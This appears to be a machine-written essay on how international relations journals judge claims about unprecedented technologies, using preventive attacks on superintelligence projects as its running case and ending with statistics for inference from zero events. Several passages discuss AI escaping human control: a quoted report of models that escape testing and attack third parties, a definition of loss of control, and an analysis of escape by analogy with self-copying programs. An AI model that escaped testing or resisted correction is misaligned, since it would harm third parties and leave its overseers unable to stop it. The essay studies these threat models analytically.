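# Historical evidence in international relations peer review and the case of unprecedented technologies

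## Cases, hypotheses and technologies without precedent

International relations (IR) is the academic study of politics among states and other actors across borders. Security studies is its branch on war, peace and the use of force. Scholars in both publish mainly through peer review, in which anonymous specialists judge a manuscript before a journal's editors decide whether to publish it. These reviewers usually expect a claim about war to rest on past wars, crises or arms races, or at least to be testable. Writers on advanced AI have trouble meeting this expectation because they often make claims about events that have never happened.

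One such claim is that a state close to superintelligence will provoke a preventive attack by its rivals, meaning an attack launched to stop a danger from maturing. The best-known version appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) released online rather than in a journal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that the leading state will either lose control of such a system, endangering every other state's survival, or keep control and be able to dominate the rest. Because rivals lose either way, they conclude, "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction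 of the nuclear powers.

Not everyone agrees. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, though they thought an attack relatively more likely from a state trying to keep a monopoly than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Policy advisers have begun to list the options. Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he included sabotage and cyberattack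 among the American responses to a Chinese lead, and put missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option.

A reviewer at a security journal would probably start with the claim's wording. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the same argument with a different threshold, a system that exceeds human capabilities across all strategically important domains, and a state could be close to one threshold and far from the other. The word "attack" is even less precise. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, uses what he admits is a broader definition of preventive war than usual. It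 covers any use of armed force or associated means, such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary ahead of a possible conflict. If one hacked laboratory is enough to confirm the claim, the claim is too weak to justify an article.

The reviewer would then ask what could prove the author wrong. A testable hypothesis is a claim stated so that some observations would count against it. Hendrycks and colleagues' account is hard to test because they expect the threat of sabotage to hold states back, so it fits both a world with attacks and a world in which nobody dares to provoke one. It would count against their account if a state visibly neared superintelligence and rivals who knew this and could interfere did not. Mueller offers a reason to think this could happen. China's leaders might prefer to let the Americans reach superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case an attack would damage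 what they hoped to steal.

### From submission to decision

Editors read a manuscript first and may refuse it without sending it to reviewers, which is known as desk rejection. In *How To Be a Peer Reviewer*, Miller, Pevehouse and colleagues, who included the editors of *International Organization* and the *American Journal of Political Science*, reported in January 2013 that editors desk-rejected 15 to 30 per cent of manuscripts, depending on the journal. Many of those manuscripts did not suit the journal's readers. An article on superintelligence could be rejected at this stage, before anybody had weighed its evidence, if an editor thought it belonged in a computer science or policy outlet.

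Manuscripts that are not desk-rejected go to anonymous reviewers, usually two or three, though each journal sets its own number. The *American Journal of Political Science* collected 1,770 finished reviews while receiving 798 new submissions, a little over two per submission even counting desk rejections. Editors try to mix specialists in the subject with people who know the wider field and people who know the method. A manuscript on AI and preventive war might therefore go to one reviewer who knows deterrence theory well and another who cares mainly about research design, and perhaps neither has followed AI closely. Authors and reviewers are not supposed to know one another's names, but Miller and colleagues concede that reviewers can often identify the author with a search engine, most easily in a small specialism.

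Reviewers have about a month, and one late report can stretch the wait to five months. They advise the editors, who decide whether to accept the paper, reject it, or invite the author to revise and resubmit. A revised manuscript generally goes back to the same reviewers. An author whose reviewer has asked for a historical case therefore has to supply one or persuade the reviewer that none is needed.

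Journals add their own written rules, but much depends on the reviewer's temperament. Miller and colleagues urge reviewers to separate fatal flaws from quibbles, and remind them that a good paper often opens a debate without settling it. This advice leaves some room for work on things that have not happened.

### Four ways of supporting a claim about war

Political scientists have studied attacks on nuclear programmes with each of the discipline's main methods, so the subject is a convenient way to illustrate them all.

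A case is one instance of the thing under study, such as a crisis, war or arms race, and a case study examines one or a few cases closely. For example, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), used declassified records to reconstruct how American officials weighed, but never carried out, an attack on China's nuclear programme between 1960 and 1964.

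The *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules by which a research project at the College of William & Mary sorts the IR articles in twelve leading journals. Under those rules, historical material counts as a qualitative method only when the author organises it to build or test a theory; scattered anecdotes do not count. By that measure, the history in *Superintelligence Strategy* is anecdote. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the American deliberations about China as evidence that people facing a rising rival have contemplated extreme measures. Both episodes support that claim, but a reviewer who knew the literature would point out that neither ended in an attack.

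A dataset study is a statistical study of many cases coded by the same rules. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), coded attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, along with occasions when governments seriously considered attacking, and found both more likely between states that had already fought each other. For a study to qualify, Maliniak and colleagues require numbers for both the supposed cause and the outcome, and some attempt to relate them to a hypothesis, so a chart of a rising trend is not enough. The method needs some states that faced the danger and attacked and others that faced it and did not, but no state has come close to superintelligence, so there are no cases to code.

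A formal model replaces cases with assumptions. The modeller writes down who the players are, what each wants and knows, and what each can do, and then derives mathematically what they would choose. In the standard example, from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), a declining state may fight now because its rising rival cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. A model needs no past instance, so *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) could present a series of games about the race to AGI while the race was still on. Showing that real governments resemble the players still requires cases, data or experiments.

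In an experiment, the researcher varies one thing and holds the rest fixed. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described to survey respondents a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that the country was a democracy, and found those respondents less willing to support a strike. The usual worry is external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting of the study, since survey respondents may not judge a strike as a president would. The codebook also classifies simulations as experiments, with or without random assignment.

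### Where the standard comes from, and who rejects it

Much of what reviewers expect of these methods goes back to *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), by the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba. They argued that statistics and case studies share one logic of inference, and that the differences between the two traditions are "only stylistic". Maliniak and colleagues quote the remark but decline to take sides.

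The book's central practical advice is to look for a theory's observable implications, the things that should be visible now if the theory is true. A researcher with few cases should work out as many of these as possible and check for them. King, Keohane and Verba used the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that this can work even for an event that happened once. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust and more common in meteorites. If an object from space struck the earth and killed the dinosaurs, rock of the right age should therefore contain a layer of iridium, which geologists found.

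The extinction of the dinosaurs, however, did happen and left traces. Evidence for the preventive-attack claim has to come from what governments do now, before anyone has a superintelligence. If leaders see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to survival, their intelligence services should already be watching the other side's data centres, and their planners should be preparing ways to disable them. Evidence of this would support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues only a little, because an implication carries weight when a competing theory predicts something different, and states spy on one another's important industries anyway.

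Alexander George and Andrew Bennett wrote *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005) as a manual for case researchers. They thought King and his co-authors had relied too much on the statistician's remedy of adding more observations. For comparing cases, they recommend asking the same questions of each, so that the researcher cannot tell a different kind of story every time. Within a single case, they recommend process tracing, which means following the supposed cause step by step to the outcome and checking each link against documents, interviews and the order of events. To study a preventive strike, a researcher would ask whether the leaders feared the rival's future power, whether they said so in private before the decision, and whether they would have struck anyway for another reason. Researchers cannot trace a decision about whether to attack a nearly finished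 superintelligence in this way, because no records of one exist.

Some scholars in the discipline reject some or all of this. Interpretive scholars want to understand what political actors mean by their words and practices, and critical scholars ask whose interests a given picture of the world serves. Maliniak and colleagues classify both as work that rejects, or does not chiefly aim at, establishing causes through the systematic collection of evidence. Such a scholar could write today about how American officials came to talk of an AI "Manhattan Project", because officials already talk this way even if the technology does not exist. The article might be excellent, but readers would not learn from it how likely an attack is.

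### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

The word covers situations that leave a researcher with very different amounts to work on.

Sometimes no instance of the technology exists. This is true of superintelligence, on either of the definitions above, as it was of the atomic bomb in 1933. Hendrycks and colleagues retell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed the harnessing of atomic power as "moonshine" that year, and how Leo Szilard read the remark and began to think about a chain reaction. A researcher studying such a technology can observe neither it nor its effects, and has to reason from theory, from its forerunners or from comparisons with other things.

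A technology can also exist for decades without producing the outcome people fear from it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Scholars can study the arsenals, the alerts and crises such as Cuba in 1962, but they cannot readily tell whether deterrence or luck kept the peace, since none of these crises ended in nuclear war. James Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, nonetheless builds on this body of theory. He argues that AGI will leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as they are now, and that fear of a rival developing it first therefore justifies fewer extreme measures than many suppose. His reasoning may be sound, but a reviewer can fairly ask how well supported his conclusions are about a war that has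 never happened, and whether they apply to a technology that, by his own account, does not yet exist.

With AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, instances exist, but on a much smaller scale than the loss of control in dispute. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily correct or stop them. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues pointed to ChaosGPT, an agent that its user had instructed to cause harm, and called such demonstrations impotent. By September 2026 TechRadar was referring in passing, perhaps with some exaggeration, to American companies whose models "frequently escape testing and attack third parties". A researcher can treat events like these as cases in the ordinary sense. The difficulty is that an agent that misbehaves and is shut down is very different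 from one that nobody can shut down, and the same causes may not operate in both.

The preventive-attack claim does not fit neatly into any of these categories. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, no state has yet come close to superintelligence, so the supposed cause has never occurred, although there have been several cases of the supposed effect. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's enrichment plant. Mueller remarks that nearly all the methods a state might use against a rival's AI programme have already been used or contemplated against nuclear ones. An author who wanted to satisfy a reviewer could thus find plenty of past preventive attacks to study, but would have more difficulty showing that a government would see a rival's training run as Israel's leaders saw those reactors.

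## What international relations journals ask for and what they publish

Whether an author must draw on past cases depends partly on the journal. In their instructions for contributors, three leading journals ask for evidence and clear argument but do not require the evidence to be historical. Authors also learn what reviewers expect by reading published articles, most of which analyse past events.

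### The written rules

*International Security* is a quarterly based at Harvard's Kennedy School. Its *Submission Guidelines* divide articles into policy, theory, history and technology. The technology category covers analyses of "the scientific and technological dimensions of international security", so a manuscript about AI and war is plainly within the journal's scope. Theory articles can propose, test, refine or apply theories about the use, threat and control of force, so an author may propose a theory without testing it. The editors also prefer articles with new conclusions or new evidence, and do not say that an article must have both.

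The journals turn away short, undocumented papers that are mainly opinion and advocacy, and they receive many of these every year. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably have had to rework *Superintelligence Strategy* before submitting it, because much of it consists of recommendations to governments.

The editors also want articles that people will read with interest for perhaps a decade or more. This is difficult for anyone writing about AI, because the journal normally takes at least eight months to publish a manuscript after submission, and an argument that depends on what one particular system could do might be out of date by then. An argument about why a declining state cannot trust a rising one would last longer. The rule therefore favours general theory over close study of current systems, even though general claims about superintelligence are the hardest to check.

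Good reviews do not guarantee publication, because the journal's five editors then choose each issue's articles from a short list. An author who persuades the reviewers that a manuscript needs no historical case must still persuade the editors, who compare it with others that may have excellent historical cases.

For more detail, the editors still send authors to Teresa Johnson's *Writing for International Security* (1991). Johnson, who was one of the journal's editors, describes the guide as advice, not rules. She asks authors to observe "norms of argument and evidence" so that later scholars can build on their work. This means stating the argument and its limits, documenting facts, addressing legitimate counter-arguments, and explaining tests well enough for readers to judge whether the author chose the evidence fairly. She does not say that the evidence must be historical. She welcomes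 unorthodox arguments because, in her view, scholars learn more from a new debate than from going over an old one, but she complains that a surprising number of submissions are closer to polemic than to argument.

Johnson also advises authors to write out their argument as a chain of causes, marking any condition that determines which outcome follows. Doing this for the preventive-attack claim requires no past case. One state nears superintelligence, its rivals find out, and they conclude that they will soon be at its mercy. They attack if they can disable its data centres, and otherwise give in or try to catch up. A reviewer can then see which links today's evidence bears on. Whether rivals would find out depends on intelligence services that already exist, and whether they could disable a data centre is partly an engineering question, but it is much harder to say what they would conclude.

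*Security Studies* is probably the journal most like *International Security*. Its undated *Guidelines for Contributors* asks for articles that "develop, test, and debate theories of international security", whether their contribution is theoretical, empirical or both, and excludes articles that are mainly about policy. When it was written, the journal received around 300 manuscripts a year and published 20 to 25 of them, or about 7.5 per cent.

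The editors of Security Studies commit to no particular theory or method in *About this journal*, which appears to be a later statement. They list original empirical research as one of several possible contributions, alongside solving an explanatory puzzle or rethinking a core concept. They still want authors to set out the evidence for an argument by the standards of their own tradition, and they rule out articles that only describe. The journal's acceptance rate is 11 per cent, but the publisher calculates it from manuscripts that received a final decision during one calendar year, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

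The publisher reports that the median manuscript gets its first decision in nine days, while the median manuscript sent to reviewers waits 75. Hardly any outside review could be finished in nine days, so it seems that about half of all submissions, and perhaps more, never reach a reviewer. That is well above the range Miller and colleagues reported for desk rejections in 2013. At this journal, an editor's first impression of whether superintelligence is a suitable subject may matter more than what reviewers think about evidence.

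*International Organization* was for decades the leading journal of international political economy, and its scope gradually broadened from the 1980s. It has stricter rules about showing one's work. Its editors ask contributors of both statistical and qualitative papers to justify their selection of cases and explain how they collected their data. Experimenters must supply their questionnaires and protocols. Formal modelers must include complete proofs with their first submission, and the journal's staff check the proofs and any statistical results before final acceptance.

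A modeller could satisfy all of these rules with a game about a race to superintelligence and no historical case. The rules are harder to meet for an author who compares AI with nuclear programmes, because that author has to defend the choice of comparison. An author who wrote about Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria but left out the American deliberations about China would have selected only cases in which the attack took place. A reviewer could reasonably object to that selection even if the journal did not ask for historical evidence.

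### A familiar way to write a case study

Reviewers judge manuscripts by unwritten conventions as well as written rules. Daniel Nexon, then an editor of *International Studies Quarterly*, wrote on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that, in a particular style of qualitative work, most people agree on what an article should look like. The author presents a puzzle, discusses the existing explanations and offers a new one, says what evidence each would lead us to expect, and tells the history of one to three cases with those expectations in mind.

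An article on preventive attack could easily follow this plan. The puzzle might be why Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 when the United States had left China's programme alone in the 1960s. One explanation might be that American officials doubted a strike would work, and another that they feared a wider war. The two explanations predict different evidence in the minutes of the officials' meetings, which the author would then read.

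An author writing about superintelligence will have trouble finding a puzzle, since a puzzle is usually something that happened when existing theories implied it would not. The author can still set out two theories of how governments will react to a rival's progress and say what each predicts. Governments should accept large economic losses to slow the rival down if they see a threat to their survival, but not if they see ordinary commercial competition. Publishing such predictions in advance would arguably be a fairer test than fitting a theory to a war whose outcome everybody knows. But the manuscript would lack the case narratives that reviewers are used to finding in the second half.

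Nexon did not suggest that every article in his journal followed the style he described. He said that *International Studies Quarterly* had published everything from computational work to post-structural work, which studies how language shapes political possibilities. He worried that some research communities have much better-developed conventions than others, which makes it hard for an editor to compare their best work. Writers on unprecedented technologies have hardly any conventions of their own, so two reviewers who both like a manuscript on the subject may still disagree about what it should contain.

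One reader replied to Nexon that many very good papers do little more than present conventional wisdom well, while papers that might open new debates are passed over. This is an impression, but a common one. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt have published a related complaint that the discipline prefers testing hypotheses to developing theory.

### How researchers classify the articles

William & Mary's Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project, whose codebook defines qualitative and quantitative work, has tried to replace such impressions with counts. Its database covers eight IR journals, including the three above, and the IR articles from four general political science journals. The April 2020 release contains 9,118 articles from 1980 to 2018.

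Maliniak and colleagues explain in the codebook that a coder reads each article's abstract, introduction and conclusion and skims the rest, which takes 12 to 15 minutes. Two people code every article separately, and a senior coder resolves their disagreements. This is a sensible way to code thousands of articles, although a coder working that quickly will sometimes miss what an author is really doing.

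The coders record which of nine historical periods an author studies in depth. The first runs from prehistory to the fall of Rome, and the last from 11 September 2001 to the "present". There is no code for the future, so an article about a war in 2040 would go under "None/Not Applicable", together with most review essays and histories of the discipline. If an author studied the Israeli strikes of 1981 and 2007 to say something about AI, the article would appear under the Cold War and the period after 2001, and the time code would not show that it was about the future. The list of subjects includes weapons systems and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but not AI or emerging technology. Nobody can therefore use these codes to find out how often the twelve journals publish articles about things that have not happened.

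Some of the method labels would nonetheless fit work on superintelligence. Coders use "analytic/non-formal conceptual" for articles that try to illuminate international politics without much empirical evidence or a formal model, and they give Kenneth Waltz and Alexander Wendt, two of the discipline's most influential theorists, as examples. They use "policy analysis" for articles that mainly evaluate policymakers' options, which would suit Stokes's list of American responses to a Chinese lead. The "counterfactual" label fits less well because it requires an explicit argument from a condition the author knows or supposes to be false, as in asking what Kennedy would have done had the Soviet Union been weaker. A state's arrival at superintelligence doesn't meet that requirement, since it may still happen.

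The coders also record whether an article is positivist, which roughly means that its author treats claims about politics as testable and looks for causes as a scientist would. They count every article that uses game theory as positivist, reasoning that game theorists make causal claims about how strategic choices produce outcomes. Root's games about the race to AGI would qualify without any data, so a high share of positivist articles in the project's results does not mean that as many tested a hypothesis against the historical record.

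### What the twelve journals printed

*International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of the trends. It covers 2,806 articles, about half of what the twelve journals published between 1980 and 2007, and smooths the figures over three years at a time.

At the beginning of the 1980s, the largest group of articles was descriptive: they recounted events or trends without testing a hypothesis or developing a broader theory. Case studies and other qualitative work became the largest group in 1983 and remained so in every year but one until 2002, when statistical work overtook them. By 2006, 53 per cent of articles were quantitative and 29 per cent qualitative. The share of positivist articles rose from 58 per cent in 1980 to almost 90 per cent in 2006.

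A political scientist writing about superintelligence in 1981 might have had an easier time in one respect, because journals then published plenty of work that did not test any claims. But most of that work described actual events, so it is not a precedent for writing about hypothetical ones.

Formal models are the obvious alternative for an author with no historical cases. Journals have long published them, but they appeared in only 13 per cent of articles over the whole period. In four journals that specialise in security and conflict, their share peaked at 21 per cent in 1987 and fell to 7 per cent around 2000. Purely conceptual articles also declined, though their share varied by journal, from 23 per cent at *Security Studies* to 41 per cent at the *European Journal of International Relations*. A new theory of AI and war with little evidence behind it would therefore not be unusual at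 *Security Studies*, at least by the standards of the years before 2008.

Anton Peez (2024), in *Is Multi-Method Research More Convincing Than Single-Method Research?*, analysed 9,033 articles from the same database, up to 2018. He focused on articles that combine case studies with statistics, which rose from 2.4 per cent of the total in 1980–2000 to 7.5 per cent in 2014–2018. For one part of his analysis, he excluded the 1,304 articles, about one in seven, that were purely conceptual or mainly about method. He also notes that formal modelling was unusually common in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, at 28 per cent, as was descriptive work in *International Security*, at 28.2 per cent.

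If the growth of combined methods leads reviewers to expect both a case study and a dataset, scholars writing about a technology without precedent, who may have neither, could find it even harder to publish. But Peez found no sign that articles combining the two were more influential. Other scholars cited them less than purely statistical articles and about as often as purely qualitative ones, and the differences were no longer statistically significant in the most recent decade he examined. He concluded that editors and reviewers should be more reluctant to ask authors for additional methods. On that view, a reviewer who likes a formal model of an AI race should probably not ask for a hurried case study of the Cuban missile crisis as well.

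In surveys Maliniak and colleagues conducted between 2004 and 2008, half of American IR scholars under 30 said statistics was their main method, compared with 8 per cent of those over 65. The younger group are now mostly in their late thirties and forties, and presumably do a good deal of the reviewing.

Constructivists hold that states' interests depend on ideas and identities as well as on material power. Only 42 per cent of American constructivists described their work as positivist, yet 68 per cent of the constructivist articles in the twelve journals were positivist. Maliniak and colleagues infer that constructivists got into the leading journals when they conformed to mainstream standards of social science. If the same holds for writers on superintelligence, those who can state hypotheses and say what would refute them will be published there first.

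Events may also change what scholars consider worth studying. In the 2006 survey, 72 per cent of American respondents said that they at least sometimes adjusted their research in response to international events, and the figure rose to 84 per cent when they were asked about events on the scale of the fall of the Berlin Wall or the attacks of 11 September 2001. The share of articles with explicit advice for policymakers averaged only 12 per cent, but it rose somewhat around the end of the Cold War and again in 2002–2003. A serious accident with an AI system would probably produce a similar rise, which would be little help to anyone trying to publish a warning before the accident.

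All these figures are getting old. In February 2026, TRIP's *Explore Our Data Dashboards* still offered its April 2020 release of article data for download. The data stop at the end of 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT was released, so they cannot show whether reviewers have since become more receptive to work on advanced AI.

### Books and other outlets

IR scholars also publish books. In *Between the Covers*, Sharman and Weaver (2013) randomly sampled 500 IR books published by five leading academic presses between 2000 and 2010, and coded them by nearly the same rules as the articles. The table compares their results with those for articles and with the main methods American scholars reported using. The comparison is approximate because a book or article may count under more than one method and the figures for articles come from different years.

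| Method | Articles in the twelve journals | Books, 2000–2010 | American scholars' main method, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 53% (2006) | 8.2% | 23% |
| Qualitative | 29% (2006) | 50.3% | 68% |
| Formal models | 13% (1980–2007) | 3% | 2% |
| Descriptive | 4.3% (2000–2007) | 38.1% | no figure |

Books resemble the work scholars say they do much more closely than journal articles do. Sharman and Weaver suggest several reasons, the plainest being that a detailed case study needs more room than a journal allows. The press editors they interviewed slightly preferred qualitative work, partly because books full of charts cost more to produce and sell fewer copies. About a fifth of books also contained policy recommendations, compared with 12 per cent of articles.

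A book suits an author who has to explain what superintelligence is before saying what states might do about it. Oxford University Press, one of the five presses in the sample, published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosophical book that did most to popularise the subject. But half of the sampled books contained qualitative research and most of the others described real events or trends, so a press's reviewers may well ask for history too, though a book is more likely to have space for it.

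Authors who mainly want to advise governments have fewer peer-reviewed outlets. Sean Lynn-Jones, who for more than twenty years had the main responsibility for reading all submissions to *International Security*, argues in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance* that it is essentially the only academic journal in its field committed to publishing policy-relevant work. He is not a neutral observer, but *The Blind Men and the Elephant* (Hoagland, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) compared security journals using TRIP data and found that *International Security* printed more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other. *Survival*, *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* also print a great deal on security policy, but none of them is a peer-reviewed academic journal, so any of them could publish an argument about sabotaging data centres without an anonymous specialist having asked what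 would refute it.

Some peer-reviewed journals outside the twelve have published work about the future. *Review of International Studies*, a British journal that is not in the TRIP database, marked an anniversary with an issue on the next fifty years. Editors who want such work can evidently ask for it, though speculation is easier to publish in a themed issue than through ordinary submissions. In 2018 the same journal published *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations*, in which Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss asked how weapons that select targets without human control might change what uses of force states consider acceptable. They argued largely from theory, when such weapons only partly existed.

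Bode has since reviewed how the discipline writes about AI more generally, in *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024). The literature she discusses covers topics such as the balance of power, disinformation and governance. Scholars of these topics, like those who write about cyber conflict, can usually point to an existing system or a proposed rule, so they have less need to defend studying something that does not exist.

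### The manuscripts that journals refuse

These counts exclude rejected manuscripts, so it is hard to say why so few articles of a given kind appear. Reviewers may dislike them, but scholars may also write few of them or submit them elsewhere.

Qualitative research presents the same problem. Maliniak and colleagues found that 68 per cent of American scholars called their work mainly qualitative, while only 29 per cent of articles were. They thought this looked like a strong bias but did not blame reviewers. Sharman and Weaver's results suggest that many qualitative scholars put their best work into books, which could also explain the gap. Scholars who use statistics may also write more articles each.

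Self-selection may be even more important for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues released their strategy online, and Stokes wrote for a think tank, where an author can publish quickly and reach officials directly. If most writers on the subject do the same, we can infer very little from a shortage of journal articles about how reviewers would treat such work. To find out, we would need to know how many manuscripts on advanced AI the journals received, how many editors rejected without review, and what reasons reviewers gave for rejecting others. *Security Studies* reports a single acceptance rate for all subjects, and the desk-rejection rates that Miller and colleagues collected are not broken down by subject either.

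A researcher could test the question more directly by sending scholars two versions of a manuscript about AI, one with a historical case and one without, and asking which they would recommend for publication. Alejandro Avenburg, John Gerring and Jason Seawright have done something similar for ordinary research. According to Peez, they showed political scientists descriptions and real examples of studies that used one method or several, and found that adding statistics to a qualitative study did little to make it more persuasive. All of those studies contained empirical evidence, so the result doesn't show how the same readers would have judged an argument without past cases.

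## What can be inferred when there are no past cases

No nearly finished superintelligence has ever existed for a state to attack, so an author cannot offer reviewers the usual comparison of cases. An author can still draw some inferences, but they are weaker than usual and depend heavily on assumptions the author has to defend.

### Why the usual comparisons fail

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a rival's lead in AI causes preventive attacks. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes, on average, when a supposed cause changes. With one cause x and one outcome y, the estimate is:

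slope = covariance of x and y ÷ variance of x

Covariance measures how much x and y vary together, and variance measures how much x varies. The researcher codes y as 1 if a state attacked a rival's AI programme to keep it from reaching superintelligence, and as 0 otherwise. Every entry for y is 0, so the covariance and the slope are both zero, whatever x measures. A slope of zero normally suggests that x has no effect on y, but here it is zero because the data contain no attacks.

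The supposed cause doesn't vary either. No state has come close to superintelligence, so x is 0 in every row and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Political scientists often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, but it has the same problem. With no attacks in the data, the model fits best when the baseline probability of attack is as near to zero as the software allows, and there is no single best estimate of what x does, even if many more peaceful years are added.

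Case comparison fails for the same reason, though less obviously. A researcher looks for two cases that are alike in most respects but ended differently, then asks what else differed between them. If all the cases ended peacefully, there is no difference in outcome to explain. The researcher can list what the cases have in common, but they share countless features, and the list can't show which of them kept the peace.

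Cases that all have the same outcome can still refute the claim that a cause always produces a different one. The Cuban crisis of 1962, for example, refutes the claim that every crisis between nuclear powers ends in nuclear war, because the supposed cause was present and the effect did not follow. The claim about superintelligence cannot yet be tested even in this way, because its supposed cause has not yet been present.

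### What 81 years without a nuclear war can tell us

Non-events are more informative when the event had many chances to occur. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which makes 81 years. Assume that the probability of nuclear war, p, is the same every year and that the years are independent of one another. The probability of 81 peaceful years in a row is then (1 − p)^81. A high p would make the peaceful record an extraordinary piece of luck, and statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives solves:

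(1 − p)^81 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 per cent

The rule of three is a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here it gives 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

The figure of 3.6 per cent a year is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Even as a bound it is not very reassuring, because it adds up to about 31 per cent over a decade. The record also gives little basis for choosing between lower values. The probability of 81 peaceful years would be 44 per cent if the true risk were 1 per cent a year, and 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. A tenfold difference in risk therefore makes the record only about twice as likely.

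A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century gives a single number. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the probability that it occurs in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no nuclear war in 81 years, that is 1/83, or 1.2 per cent, for the next year. The rule keeps the assumption of a constant risk and adds another, that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before we see any evidence. A common alternative to the second assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and yields about 0.6 per cent, so the choice of starting assumption can halve the answer even after 81 years of data.

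With no trials, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half, which is the average of the values assumed at the start. An author who puts the chance of a preventive attack at 50 per cent because nobody knows has learned nothing from the absence of cases. The number also depends on how the author lists the possibilities. Equal weights give an attack a probability of one half if the list is attacking or not attacking, but one third if it is attacking, giving in or trying to catch up. The 95 per cent upper bound with no trials is 100 per cent, which accurately reflects the lack of evidence.

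A reviewer could object to the nuclear calculation on several grounds. The risk was surely not the same in October 1962 as in 1995, and a near miss in one year may make leaders more careful in the next. The count also starts just after the only wartime use of nuclear weapons. If we count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a nuclear war, there has been one in 82 years, and Laplace's figure doubles to 2.4 per cent. A year may also be the wrong unit. If almost all the danger lay in crises, and there were ten serious ones, the upper bound is about 26 per cent per crisis. Finally, if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count the years, so the record survivors see is bound to make the world look somewhat safer than it was.

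### Which non-events count

The choice of trials matters even more when somebody argues that AI will not escape human control because past technologies did not. The argument seems strong because the list of past technologies is long. With 1,000 inventions and no escapes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the probability of escape, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent for the next invention.

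A negative case is one in which the outcome being studied did not occur. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) proposed that researchers should count only those negative cases in which the outcome could have occurred. They begin with Theda Skocpol's study of social revolutions, which compared countries that had revolutions with a few that did not. Skocpol left out the United States in 1900, and few would say she should have included it. Without a rule of this kind, irrelevant cases would count as support for a hypothesis. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe would count as evidence that all ravens are black.

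Mahoney and Goertz's working rule is roughly to include a case if at least one of the theory's causes was present, unless another factor rules out the outcome. In the argument about technology, the outcome is a loss of control that people cannot readily reverse, not just an accident. A boiler can explode and a dam can burst, but neither can copy itself or work around an attempt to switch it off. The rule therefore excludes most of the 1,000 inventions. The remaining cases are things that act or spread without further human help, such as self-copying computer programs and perhaps organisms that people have bred and released.

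If only five technologies qualify and none of them escaped, the exact upper bound is 45 per cent, and Laplace's rule gives one in seven. But it is doubtful that none escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of computers. Administrators cleared it up within days, so it is debatable whether it counts as an escape, and the same is true of the AI agents that have got out of tests. Still, an author who restricts the list to relevant cases can no longer treat it as obvious that technologies stay under control.

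The principle removes a bad argument for reassurance, but it gives no reason to think that AI will escape. It also requires a theory of what makes escape possible, which is what the two sides disagree about. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary tool will put it in the same category as the boilers. According to *Appendix F*, a note on negative cases in a study from Cambridge University Press, the principle is most useful for theories that sort cases into types, and less so for theories about probabilities. If the chance of escape rises gradually as systems become more capable, the author has to decide when it is large enough to count.

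The principle makes less difference to the nuclear calculation. Two nuclear-armed states could not have fought each other before the first Soviet test in August 1949, so an author studying that kind of war should leave out the four years before it. The rule of three then gives 3.9 per cent instead of 3.7.

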